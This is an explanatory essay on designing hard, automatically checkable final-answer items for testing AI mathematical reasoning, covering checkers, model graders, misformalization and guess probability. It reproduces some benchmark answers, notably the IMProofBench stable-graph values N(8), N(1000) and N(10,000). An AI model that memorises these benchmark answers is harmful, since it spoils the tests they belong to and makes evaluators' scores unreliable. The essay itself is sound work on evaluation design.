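# Designing hard-to-guess, automatically checkable answers for testing superhuman reasoning

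## Why hard tests of AI rely on answers a program can check

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing AI systems. A computer program often scores the hardest benchmarks, which limits evaluators to questions whose answers a program can check. Test designers have developed this method furthest in mathematics, which also provides most of the evidence about it.

An *item* is one test question together with its rule for scoring a response. Many items have an *answer key*, a stored answer with which the response must agree. The *checker* is the program that decides whether to accept a response. Suppose an item asks how many ways there are to cover a 2-by-10 strip with dominoes. The answer key is 89, and the checker accepts a response if the number on its last line is 89, without doing any mathematics about dominoes. This is a *final-answer item*, which means it is scored only on a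 short result and not on the reasoning behind it.

The older way to grade difficult mathematics is to have an expert read it. Coordinators at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students, read contestants' proofs, and journals send papers to referees. This requires readers who can catch mistakes, and there were too few of them even before AI systems began to write proofs. *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a Computational Complexity blog post about a mathematics conference, described long, specialized proofs that few qualified referees were willing to check carefully. In *Mathslopapocalypse*, Grossman (2026) recalled asking a specialist how many people in the world could understand her work and being told perhaps 20 or 30.

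On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by one of its models, covering 372 open problems. One paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which optimization problems are hard even to approximate. The next day, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof of the conjecture for years, and she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. If even the best-placed reader cannot follow a proof, her failure to find an error is weak evidence that the proof has none.

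A program can check some proofs far faster than a person can. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics until November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's Claude models and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step of an argument. Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, which ran past 250,000 pages. A referee who spent five minutes on each page would need about ten working years. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded that an independent checking program accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes.

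### Finding an answer and checking it

Automatic grading is possible because finding an answer can be much harder than checking one. For example, if you look for a prime factor of 8,051 by trying the primes in order, you won't find one until the 23rd attempt, 83, but you can check the full answer, 83 × 97, with one multiplication.

Each extra digit in the smaller factor makes this kind of search for factors about ten times longer, while the multiplication grows only a little. Better search methods exist, but they also need a great deal of computation as the numbers grow. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributed the result to coordinated computing capacity rather than a new algorithm, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After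 RSA-260*, counted it as the second factoring record in 16 days. Multiplying the two factors together takes roughly 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop does in an instant.

A problem whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check has a *generator–verifier gap*. Wei calls this property asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, and gives sudoku and crosswords as everyday examples. Wei also connects it to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This should slightly worry test designers, because a checker that can score a test can also supply rewards in training. The kinds of tasks that are easiest to grade are therefore also the easiest to train a model on.

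Nobody has proved that the gap between solving and checking is permanent, for factoring or for most other problems that seem to have one. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) explains the general question, P versus NP, which is roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The question was still open on December 3, 2026. Some gaps have narrowed, however. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that AI agents had found a more efficient way to factor the 1,024-bit numbers in some older encryption keys, though keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. A test item that relies on such a gap is therefore hard relative to the methods known when its author wrote it.

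### Four kinds of output a program can check

Some tests match a short answer to a key. The domino item works this way, as do the main problems in FrontierMath, a program for testing AI on advanced mathematics run by the research group Epoch AI. In a pencil-and-paper contest, this format is usually too limited to test serious mathematics. vEnhance (2024), writing in *FrontierMath* as an IMO coordinator, noted that many olympiad problems have no answer to state, and that those that do tend to have one that is easy to guess and hard to prove. But an AI system can run code and look things up, so a problem author can ask for a number that the solver can reach only by devising and running an algorithm. The algorithm then partly replaces the proof, though vEnhance called it an imperfect replacement.

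Some tests ask for an object with required properties, which a program can check without an answer key. Computational Complexity gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But a program can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 pairs. Evaluators can therefore pose questions that nobody has answered, as Epoch AI does with a set of open problems that each have a purpose-built checking program. If no such group of 300 exists, however, there is no list to submit and the program has nothing to check.

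**A formal proof** is written in a computer language so that software can check every step. It can prove statements that no single object can settle, such as a claim about all whole numbers. Lean is the proof assistant (software for writing and checking such proofs) that AI evaluations use most. The software confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. A mismatch between the two is called a *misformalization*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean certificate, but that at the time of writing nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For the Riemann hypothesis, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had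 vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

An item can ask for a program, which the checker runs on a list of inputs, comparing the outputs with the expected ones, as programming contests do. Because any list of tests is finite, it can miss errors. A sorting program can pass a thousand tests and still crash on an empty list if no test contains one.

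A checker makes a *false accept* when it passes a wrong response and a *false reject* when it fails a right one. If the domino checker accepts any response that contains "89", it will pass a response that mentions 89 but gives 88 as its final answer. If it requires digits, it will fail a response that ends with "eighty-nine". Small error rates matter most for very low and very high scores. Suppose a system can solve 2 items out of 100, and the checker wrongly accepts 3% of the other 98 responses. The expected score is then about 5, and more than half of it is error. Near the top, false rejects keep a perfect solver's score below 100.

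The evidence for replacing rigid checkers with *model graders* alone is poor. These are language models that score another system's response, and they can read whole proofs. *Toward Unified Evaluation of Mathematical AI*, a survey, sorts the ways of grading mathematics into six families, including symbolic checkers, formal proof verifiers, model graders and human experts. It combines published results with a new study of 150 cases and reports agreement between families of 0.04 to 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Model graders also tended to be lenient in the same places as process reward models, which score a solution step by step. This shared over-acceptance appeared in 48% of disagreements, so using both gives less protection than two independent graders would.

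Even when a checker never errs, an evaluator may learn little from a correct answer about whether an AI system can do the reasoning, because the system may have guessed. In a discussion among Lean users about FrontierMath, Rute (2024) asked what follows if a system has good mathematical intuition and simply guesses the right number. The *guess probability* of an item is the chance that a solver who has not done the intended reasoning still gives the accepted answer.

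A strong check does not prevent someone from guessing the answer. According to Aaronson (2026) in *Now It Can Be Told*, the cryptographer Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of an unreleased Anthropic paper. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a text, but nobody can feasibly work backward from it to the text. Michael DeBono recovered the title by using two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. Although the hash worked as designed, there were too few plausible titles to prevent guessing.

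### From school problems to unsolved ones

Designers have changed the content of these tests several times in a few years, mostly because of *saturation*, which happens when scores are so near the maximum that a test no longer separates systems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* recounts that high-school mathematics still challenged AI systems in mid-2024. Contest problems came next. Those with numerical answers, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), were convenient because a program could grade them, but they tested a narrow skill. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and that the hard part is calculating correctly in about 12 minutes. Its author had helped select problems for contests with numerical answers and found that creative problems of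 this kind were surprisingly hard to write.

Proof contests remained difficult for AI a little longer. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Not long afterward, in an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt took for granted that basically every frontier model had a gold from the latest olympiad. If so, a gold medal can no longer be used to rank the leading models.

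Research-level problems with final answers already existed. The main FrontierMath set, from 2024, contains several hundred unpublished problems that Epoch AI describes as ranging from undergraduate to research level. By the end of 2025, AI systems were solving problems designed to be solvable only by top human experts.

The last step was to use problems with no known solution. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many such problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed status from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, although some of the solutions were years old and had gone unnoticed. Such oversights show why a solution to an open problem is hard to interpret as a test result. The problem may have defeated many strong mathematicians, or hardly anyone may have tried it. Epoch AI raised the same doubt about the first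 AI solutions to Erdős problems and built its own collection of open problems partly in response. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a mathematician gives another reason for the collection, which is that checking AI solutions by hand had become extremely labor-intensive.

### What "superhuman" means in late 2026

AI systems soon began solving the open problems. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, they had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding its new results on ten open problems took about $2,000 of computation. OpenAI's October release came from attempts on about 4,000 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems in the release as fully solved and another 27% as solved in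 special cases. It soon withdrew three of the papers and repaired 14. The Riemann hypothesis was solved in November. Three days later, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP question had been open since the 1970s.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, concludes that frontier systems have become superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. On this record that is a fair description, and its wording is usefully narrow. It concerns finding solutions. It does not mean that the systems can solve any problem put to them, since more than nine in ten of the problems behind the October release yielded no published result. Nor does it cover explaining a proof to other mathematicians, where Moshkovitz's experience and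 the 250,000 pages on the Riemann hypothesis point to a real weakness. Choosing which problems deserve the effort is a further skill, and a count of solved problems does not measure it.

All of these tasks are mathematical, but only some of them end in something a program can check. Anyone who designs or reads a test of this kind therefore needs to consider what the format excludes and what they can conclude from a score.

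## Choosing the form of the answer and comparing it with the key

Mathematicians mostly ask general questions, such as what all objects of some kind look like, or whether a statement holds in every case. The answer is a theorem with a proof, which a program cannot match against a key. To turn the question into a final-answer item, an author looks for a short result that a solver would struggle to reach without the general answer. The choice of result determines how much of the original work the item still requires and how reliably a program can compare a response with the key.

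### One general question and three numbers

*IMProofBench*, the mathematician Johannes Schmitt's plan for a test of research-level proof writing, pairs each main question with short subquestions that have unique answers. Ideally, a solver would get every subquestion right if and only if they had fully solved the main question. In one example, the main question is to find a concise formula for N(g), the number of "stable graphs" of genus g with three edges, and the subquestions are to compute N(3), N(8) and N(1000).

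A graph here is a set of points, called vertices, with edges between them. Several edges may join the same two vertices, and an edge may join a vertex to itself. A stable graph is in one piece, and each vertex is labeled with a whole number, which may be 0 only if at least three edge ends meet there. The genus is the sum of the labels plus the number of independent closed loops. With three edges, the number of independent loops is 4 minus the number of vertices.

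N(g) is the sum, over all unlabeled shapes, of the number of ways to label each shape. A connected graph with three edges can have 11 shapes: two with four vertices, four with three, four with two, and one with a single vertex and three loops. Two labelings count as the same if a symmetry of the shape turns one into the other. For g = 8, the labels on a chain of four vertices add up to 8 because the chain has no closed loops, and none of them can be 0 because no vertex has three edge ends. There are 35 ways to write 8 as an ordered sum of four positive integers. Reversing the chain pairs off these sums, except for 3 that read the same in both directions, so the chain contributes (35 + 3)/2 = 19 graphs. The other ten shapes contribute 95, so N(8) = 114.

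Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), in *IMProofBench*, the paper on the finished test, give the general formula. From g = 3 onward, N(g) is a cubic polynomial whose lower coefficients depend on the remainder when you divide g by 6. For remainder 4 it is

N(g) = g³/9 + 7g²/8 + 5g/12 − 16/9,

which makes N(1000) equal to 111,986,526.

A patient person can find N(3) = 9 by drawing the graphs, and a short program can find N(8) by listing them, so these two subquestions mainly test whether the solver has understood the definition. N(1000) is harder, but perhaps not by much, since a program that lists ten million graphs a second would finish in 11 seconds. The finished test uses N(10,000) = 111,198,615,276 instead. The same program would need about three hours to list that many graphs, which gives the solver a reason to count shape by shape.

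Even the large case doesn't require a proof or a closed formula. The values of N at 4, 10, 16 and 22, which all leave remainder 4 when divided by 6, are 21, 201, 684 and 1,614. Only one cubic passes through these four points, and at 1,000 it gives exactly the right number. A solver who only suspects that the pattern is cubic can therefore extrapolate from four small cases. GPT-5 used a better-justified version of this method. It derived the form of the formula from theory, fitted the coefficients to computed values, and got full marks from the human grader. Grok 4 submitted a brief sketch with a formula that still contained a sum of g − 2 terms, and got two marks out of three. Such a sum gives the same numbers as the closed formula, so the subquestions can't distinguish the two answers.

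The published solution also wrongly gives the number of shapes as ten, but its stated values are correct only with all 11. Without the single vertex with three loops, N(3) would be 8. Anyone comparing only the final numbers would miss this error because those numbers are correct.

Across the whole test, the subquestions fall well short of Schmitt's ideal. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the final answers but completely solved only an estimated 49% of the proof problems. On the 40 questions with both parts, the correlation between subquestion scores and the human graders' marks was 0.51. Schmitt and colleagues call final answers a useful proxy, which seems fair for comparing models across many problems, but they would be a poor basis for saying that a model had solved any particular one.

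### Counts, constants and larger objects

Many theorems are classifications, which list every object of a certain kind. The IMProofBench guidelines for contributors suggest asking for a classification and then asking how many classes there are. To count correctly, a solver has to know when two descriptions refer to the same object, which is often the hard part. But the count doesn't show any of the objects, and a solver who misses one class and lists another twice still gets the right total. In one of Schmitt's examples, the main question asks for the pieces of a geometric space and the maps that fit them together, but the subquestions ask only for the number of pieces, so a solver could get the maps entirely wrong and still answer every subquestion correctly.

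An author can also ask for the constant in a growth estimate. For large g, N(g) is close to g³/9, so the item could ask for 1/9. The solver then needs to find only the dominant part of the count. Only the two shapes with four vertices contribute to the g³ term, 1/12 from the chain and 1/36 from the star, so the item doesn't test the other nine of the 11 shapes. A fraction like 1/9 is also much easier to guess than a nine-digit number.

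If the main question is whether a claim is true, Schmitt plans to ask about variations of it. One example asks whether a claim holds for all finite groups (which describe the symmetries of objects), for all abelian ones (where the order of operations makes no difference), and for all cyclic ones. This tests whether the solver knows where the claim breaks down, but it yields less information than the number of subquestions suggests. The counterexample in Schmitt's solution is an abelian group, so a solver who finds it has answered the first two subquestions at once and has shown the grader only two "no" answers.

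A matrix or polynomial holds more information than a single number. If the stable-graph item asked for all four coefficients of the cubic for remainder 4, the solver could no longer ignore most of the problem. Every shape would affect the answer, including the single vertex with three loops, which adds 1 to the constant term. The answer would still not include a proof.

A larger object is harder to compare with the key because it usually has several correct forms. In training experiments, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model grader becomes highly important when answers are difficult to verify. Contest datasets avoid much of this problem because many of their answers are plain numbers.

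That convenience affects which mathematics gets tested. Schmitt objects that short answers don't represent research practice, invite shortcuts and educated guesses, and put abstract areas such as set theory and logic at a disadvantage. The last objection is the hardest to design around. A combinatorialist can usually find something to count, but a logician may have to invent an artificial numerical consequence of a theorem, and the item then tests the artificial part too.

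### Hiding one step of a proof

Another approach is to hide one formula in a published proof and ask the solver to restore it, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) do in *Mask-Proof*. They extracted 835 theorems with their proofs from 403 papers posted between August and October 2025, and ended up with 292 items, all of which human mathematicians checked.

An AI coding agent chose up to three steps to hide in each proof, with a separate question for each. Its instructions were to choose a complete formula that the proof depends on and that the solver cannot work out from the neighboring lines. The agent also searched the paper for definitions and earlier results that the step relies on, and added them to the question. When the researchers left this material out, the scores of three models dropped by 11% to 23%.

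The choice of step mattered even more. On the chosen steps, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 29.0% and its reasoning version 49.2%. When the researchers hid random steps instead, the scores were 74.4% and 74.0%, almost no difference. In 30 proofs, the researchers hid each candidate step in turn to measure how often a model could fill the gap by a shortcut. The rate was 90.0% for bookkeeping steps, 77.9% for algebraic manipulations, and a still high 52.9% for steps that apply a lemma or theorem.

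To restore a well-chosen step, a solver has to follow the argument closely enough to see what is missing, but doesn't have to find the argument itself. Zhang and colleagues tried the method on 30 olympiad-level problems for which experts had already graded full proofs by seven models. OpenAI's o3 restored 52.9% of the hidden steps, but its own proofs had earned only 20.5% of the available points. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 32.9% and 4.3%. The two methods ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.79, so hidden steps may be good enough to rank models. But hidden-step scores greatly overstate how much of a proof a model can produce alone.

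The lines after the gap could reveal the formula. When the researchers removed nearly all of them, the scores of two models fell only slightly, from 23.8% to 23.1% and from 24.4% to 20.8%. Both models were fairly weak, though, and a stronger one might infer more from the later lines.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) applies the same idea to proofs in a simple formal language. It randomly hides between 30% and 90% of the formulas, rule names and rule inputs in a proof. The gaps constrain one another, so filling them one by one from local clues is much harder. Because the language is formal, a program can check whether a completed proof is valid, even if it differs from the original.

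### FrontierMath's answer format

Evan Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, writes that organizers of contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad want problems that require a new idea, use only elementary mathematics, and take little work once the solver has the idea. FrontierMath problems also require insight, he explains, but they may need long computations and highly specialized knowledge.

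Chen cites two examples of accepting an algorithm in place of a proof: the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. In both, the algorithm has to be correct, and usually fast, but solvers don't have to explain why it is correct. N(10,000) would suit Project Euler well. According to Chen, FrontierMath's organizers ruthlessly rejected problems that a solver could guess by "engineer's induction", which means assuming that a pattern in small cases continues. They might have rejected the stable-graph item, given how well four small values predict the rest.

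FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the June 2026 version, which has 295 problems in the first three tiers and 43 in Tier 4, the hardest. The model under test submits a short Python function called `answer()`, which takes no input and returns an object of the type the question specifies. This is often an integer or an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. The checker runs the function for at most 30 seconds and awards one point or none. The model is also asked to explain its reasoning, but the explanation earns no points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* sets out the same rules for Tier 4.

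While working, the model can run Python code any number of times. Each run can last up to 30 seconds and keeps no variables from earlier runs. Besides Python's standard library and SymPy, the model can use NumPy and SciPy for numerical work, mpmath and gmpy2 for high-precision arithmetic, NetworkX for graphs, galois for finite fields, and pyadic for p-adic numbers. The whole session is limited to 1,000,000 tokens (word fragments), including both those the model reads and those it writes. At 660,000 tokens, the model must submit an answer in its next message.

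This format removes several sources of error, because the checker doesn't have to search a page of prose for the answer and the type of object is fixed in advance. A function can also return a number that would be impractical to write out, such as 3 to the power of 100,000, which has 47,713 digits. A small drawback is that the required type gives the solver a hint. A solver who learns that the answer is an integer can discard any approach that leads to a fraction.

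### Deciding whether two answers are equal

Most tests let the model answer in ordinary text, so the checker first has to find the answer. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) shows how much the choice of checker can distort the score. It scored the same responses from a small model, Qwen3-8B, to 500 standard problems in three ways. The prompt asked for a last line beginning with "Answer:", and a checker that searched only for that line gave the model 18.55%. The model often put its answer in a LaTeX box instead, and searching the box as well raised the score to 78.15%. Comparing the answers algebraically rather than as text raised it to 96.35%.

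A bad checker can reverse the result of an experiment. The same post also reports the model's accuracy after training that made its responses shorter and plainer. Accuracy rose from 18.55% to 84.97% with the checker that looked only for the "Answer:" line, but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% with the algebraic checker. The training had mostly changed how the model wrote its answers.

Whole numbers are the easiest answers to compare once the checker has extracted them from the response. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses Korean university-entrance questions, compared fixed rules with a model grader on items with integer answers. The two methods agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 responses. But this comparison excludes about a quarter of the original 95,072 responses, because the rules failed to extract an answer from them.

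Even a fraction can lead a checker to reject a correct answer. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) used a checker that tidies up LaTeX code and then mostly compares text. It accepts several ways of typesetting ½ as the same answer but treats ½ and 0.5 as different. Question writers can prevent some of these false rejections by specifying a form, such as a fraction in lowest terms.

A symbolic checker uses algebra instead. To compare (x − 1)² with x² − 2x + 1, it can multiply out the first expression and compare coefficients. This always works for polynomials with rational coefficients. But Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can always determine whether two expressions in one variable are equal if they can combine rational numbers, π, the logarithm of 2, and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions.

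In the proof, Richardson showed how to turn any equation from a certain class into an expression F that drops below 1 somewhere if the equation has a whole-number solution, and nowhere otherwise. The sine function makes this possible, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. The functions |F − 1| and F − 1 are the same exactly when F never drops below 1. A program that could always decide whether two expressions are equal could therefore decide, for every equation in the class, whether it has a whole-number solution. Earlier work had shown that no program can do that.

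Few test answers resemble Richardson's expressions, but SymPy may still fail to simplify the difference of two equal expressions to zero. A checker that treats every failed simplification as a wrong answer will reject some correct ones, so it is better to choose answers with a standard form, such as integers, fractions or polynomials.

Numerical comparison avoids some of this difficulty. The checker substitutes several values for x and tests whether the two expressions agree. Two different cubics can agree at no more than three values of x, so if the checker picks x at random from a million whole numbers, its chance of accepting a wrong cubic is at most three in a million. Other functions have no such simple guarantee, although agreement at many random points is usually good evidence.

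Because computers round decimals, a numerical checker also needs a tolerance. *SLMJury* (2026) treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than one part in a billion of the larger one. It handles zero separately, since by this measure the difference between zero and any other number is always 100%. The rule suits decimals but can be too loose for large whole numbers. One billionth of N(10,000) is about 111, so a solver who forgot the single vertex with three loops would be off by one and still pass, whereas an exact comparison would catch the mistake.

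### Letting a model compare the answers

Many evaluators now use a model grader for answers that rule-based checkers handle badly. This is a much narrower task than grading a proof, because the grader has the key and only needs to decide whether two short answers mean the same thing. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel et al., 2026) presents cases in which the symbolic checkers of two popular frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, misjudge answers, and reports clear improvements from a model grader. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives its grader written rules: n(n+1)/2 equals n²/2 + n/2, the order of a set's elements doesn't matter, and an incomplete answer is wrong.

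A common approach is to check answers with rules first and send those the rules reject to a model. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), SymPy makes the first comparison. If it fails or cannot decide, Claude Opus 5 compares the response with both the key and a worked solution. In *StudyBench* (2026), the rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers, and the model accepted another 1,753 that the rules had rejected. If all these verdicts are right, the rules alone found fewer than 30% of the correct answers.

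This arrangement can only raise a score, because the model grader checks only the answers that the rules reject. It could also wrongly accept any of those answers. *StudyBench* uses both stages for its leaderboard but only the rules as a reward in training. This is sensible because training on the grader's verdicts would push a model toward whatever wrong answers the grader tends to accept.

Zhang and colleagues compared their model grader with two experts on 1,273 restored proof steps, and it agreed with them 96.8% of the time. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) found a case where model grading was much less reliable. They revised Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, and kept 4,181 that suit comparison with a key. They then scored five models with two graders: Omni-Judge, a small model that Omni-MATH's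 creators had trained for grading, and the general-purpose GPT-5 mini.

| Model tested | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |

Kimi K2 Thinking came first with one grader and Gemini 3 Pro with the other. The graders' scores also differed more on harder problems. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap was 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12.0 points on the hardest quarter.

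To find out which grader was at fault, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the graders disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases they examined, excluding those where the problem or its key was faulty. This rate applies only to disagreements, and the graders agreed on most answers. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge made these errors on about 6.5% of all GPT-5's answers. That estimate leaves out any answers that both graders misjudged.

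Even so, GPT-5's overall score barely changed. The two totals imply that Omni-Judge rejected roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted roughly 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected, so most of the errors canceled out. Similar totals from two graders are therefore weak evidence that either is reliable. A better check is to compare their verdicts item by item and have a person read the disagreements.

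Some of Omni-Judge's mistakes were elementary. It rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the key gave 1/2 + √93/6, though SymPy could have shown at once that the two are equal. In a harder case, the key gave the sum, over every i from 1 to n, of the smaller of n + 1 − i and 2i − 1, and GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3 rounded up. For n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 also rounds up to 7. Omni-Judge rejected the answer partly because only one of the expressions involved rounding, but the mathematicians, with help from several AI models, confirmed that the two always agree.

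The grader should be chosen as carefully as the items, but convenience can lead to a poor choice. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) had each model judge its own answers and acknowledged this as a limitation. A model that confuses two expressions while solving a problem may well confuse them again while grading.

A better grader also can't fix an item whose form doesn't suit a key. The 247 problems that Ballon and colleagues set aside included 115 that asked for a proof, with keys such as "Proven". Another 54 asked for an estimate. In one of these, GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.44 points under the contest's own scoring rule, but Omni-Judge marked it wrong because it differed from the exact value. The set also included 61 problems that had come with a picture, which was often missing from the dataset. In 28 of them, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the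 information to solve the problem, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong.

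## Making the answer hard to guess

A designer can learn very little from the number of possible answers about how easy an item is to guess, because few solvers guess blindly. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. But in the item about covering a 2-by-10 strip with dominoes, a solver can count the coverings of strips of length 1 to 5 and get 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. A solver who recognizes the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, can continue it to 89 and will almost certainly be right, even without knowing why the pattern holds.

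### Guess probability

An item's guess probability, g, is the highest probability that a solver would give to any single answer if they knew the subject and had worked a few small cases but hadn't done the intended reasoning. The solver would submit that answer, so g is also their chance of success if their confidence is about right. For the domino item, g is close to 100%.

Extra tries help a guesser. If each of k independent tries succeeds with probability g, the chance that at least one succeeds is

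1 − (1 − g)^k.

If each guess has a 1% chance of being right (g = 1%), the chance that at least one is right is 9.6% for 10 independent tries and 47% for 64. If the solver never repeats a guess and each answer is 1% likely, 64 tries give a 64% chance. Extra tries don't help a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

Any value of g therefore applies only to a particular number of tries and set of tools. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI's o3-mini (high) scored 20% on FrontierMath with eight tries per problem, and 32% when it could use Python. If g were 1% on every problem with one try, a system that could solve none of them would score 7.7% with eight tries.

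A designer also needs to know how many of the correct answers came from reasoning. Suppose a system truly solves a share s of the items and guesses once on each of the others. It then gets s + (1 − s)g of the items right, and the share of its correct answers that it reasoned out is

s / (s + (1 − s)g).

| True solve rate | g = 0.1% | g = 1% | g = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 67% | 17% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 53% |
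| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

Guessing matters most on a new, very hard test, where a few correct answers also attract the most attention. If a model can solve 2% of the problems and has a 1% chance of guessing each of the others, about a third of its correct answers are luck. If it can solve 50%, only about 1% of them are.

An evaluator can try to correct the score for lucky guesses. If the measured score is m and the probability of guessing correctly is g, the true solve rate is (m − g)/(1 − g). But when scores are low, the result depends heavily on g, and the estimate of g is uncertain. A score of 3% implies a solve rate of about 2% if g is 1%, but only about 1% if g is 2%.

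### Three yes/no questions

Yes/no questions are the easiest to guess, even in sets. The three IMProofBench subquestions about all finite, all abelian and all cyclic groups have eight possible answer patterns, so a blind guess seems to have a 12.5% chance of getting all three right.

However, every cyclic group is abelian. If the claim holds for all finite groups, it must hold for the abelian ones, and if it holds for those, it must hold for the cyclic ones. Only four patterns are logically possible:

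- It holds for all finite groups.
- It fails for some finite groups but holds for all abelian ones.
- It fails for some abelian groups but holds for all cyclic ones.
- It fails even for some cyclic groups.

A solver who knows only these definitions has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. The wording probably also lets the solver discard the first pattern, because an author has little reason to ask about abelian and cyclic groups separately if the claim holds for every finite group. A solver who also assumes that the answer changes from one class of groups to another can discard the last pattern, which leaves two patterns and a g of about 50%.

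Marking each subquestion separately would help the guesser even more. If the four patterns are equally likely, "no" for all finite groups and "yes" for cyclic groups are each right three times in four, and either answer for abelian groups is right half the time. A solver who knows nothing about the claim would average two-thirds of the marks.

It is better to give credit only when every answer in the set is correct, and to choose questions whose answers don't constrain one another. Seven unrelated yes/no questions have 128 possible answer patterns, so a blind guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Getting the chance that low with nested questions, like the ones about groups, would take 100 questions.

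### Shortcuts and how to block them

A solver can extrapolate from small cases, as in the domino item, so a designer might choose a problem in which the obvious pattern breaks. For example, suppose straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, and no three lines cross at the same place inside. With 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, the lines cut the disk into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. If the number kept doubling, 20 points would give 524,288 regions, but the correct number is 5,036.

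This trap catches only a careless solver. Drawing the sixth case gives 31 regions, which rules out doubling. A solver who assumes the formula is a polynomial of degree 4 can fit one to the first five values and get the correct answer, 5,036. A stronger defense is to make each case slow to compute. A solver needs at least as many values as the formula has unknown coefficients, so extrapolation fails if a computer can't compute that many in the time allowed.

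Other guesses rely on what answers usually look like. In many contest problems, a symmetric expression is largest when all its variables are equal. Suppose x, y and z are at least 0 and add up to 3, and the solver must find the largest value of x²y + y²z + z²x. Setting all three to 1 gives 3, but the maximum is 4, at x = 2, y = 1 and z = 0. Solvers who assume the variables are equal will get items like this wrong, but if a test contained only such items, solvers would learn to expect unequal values.

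This item has another weakness, because a program that tries a few thousand combinations of x, y and z will find 4 almost immediately. To block brute-force search, a designer can choose a case that is far too large to search but still easy for someone with the right method. N(10,000) is too small, since a model could in principle split the three-hour listing of its stable graphs into about 370 of FrontierMath's 30-second runs. Listing the roughly 10²⁶ graphs for N(1,000,000,000) would take some 350 billion years at the same speed. But a larger number doesn't block extrapolation, because a solver can still find the cubic formula that way and use it to get the larger value just as easily.

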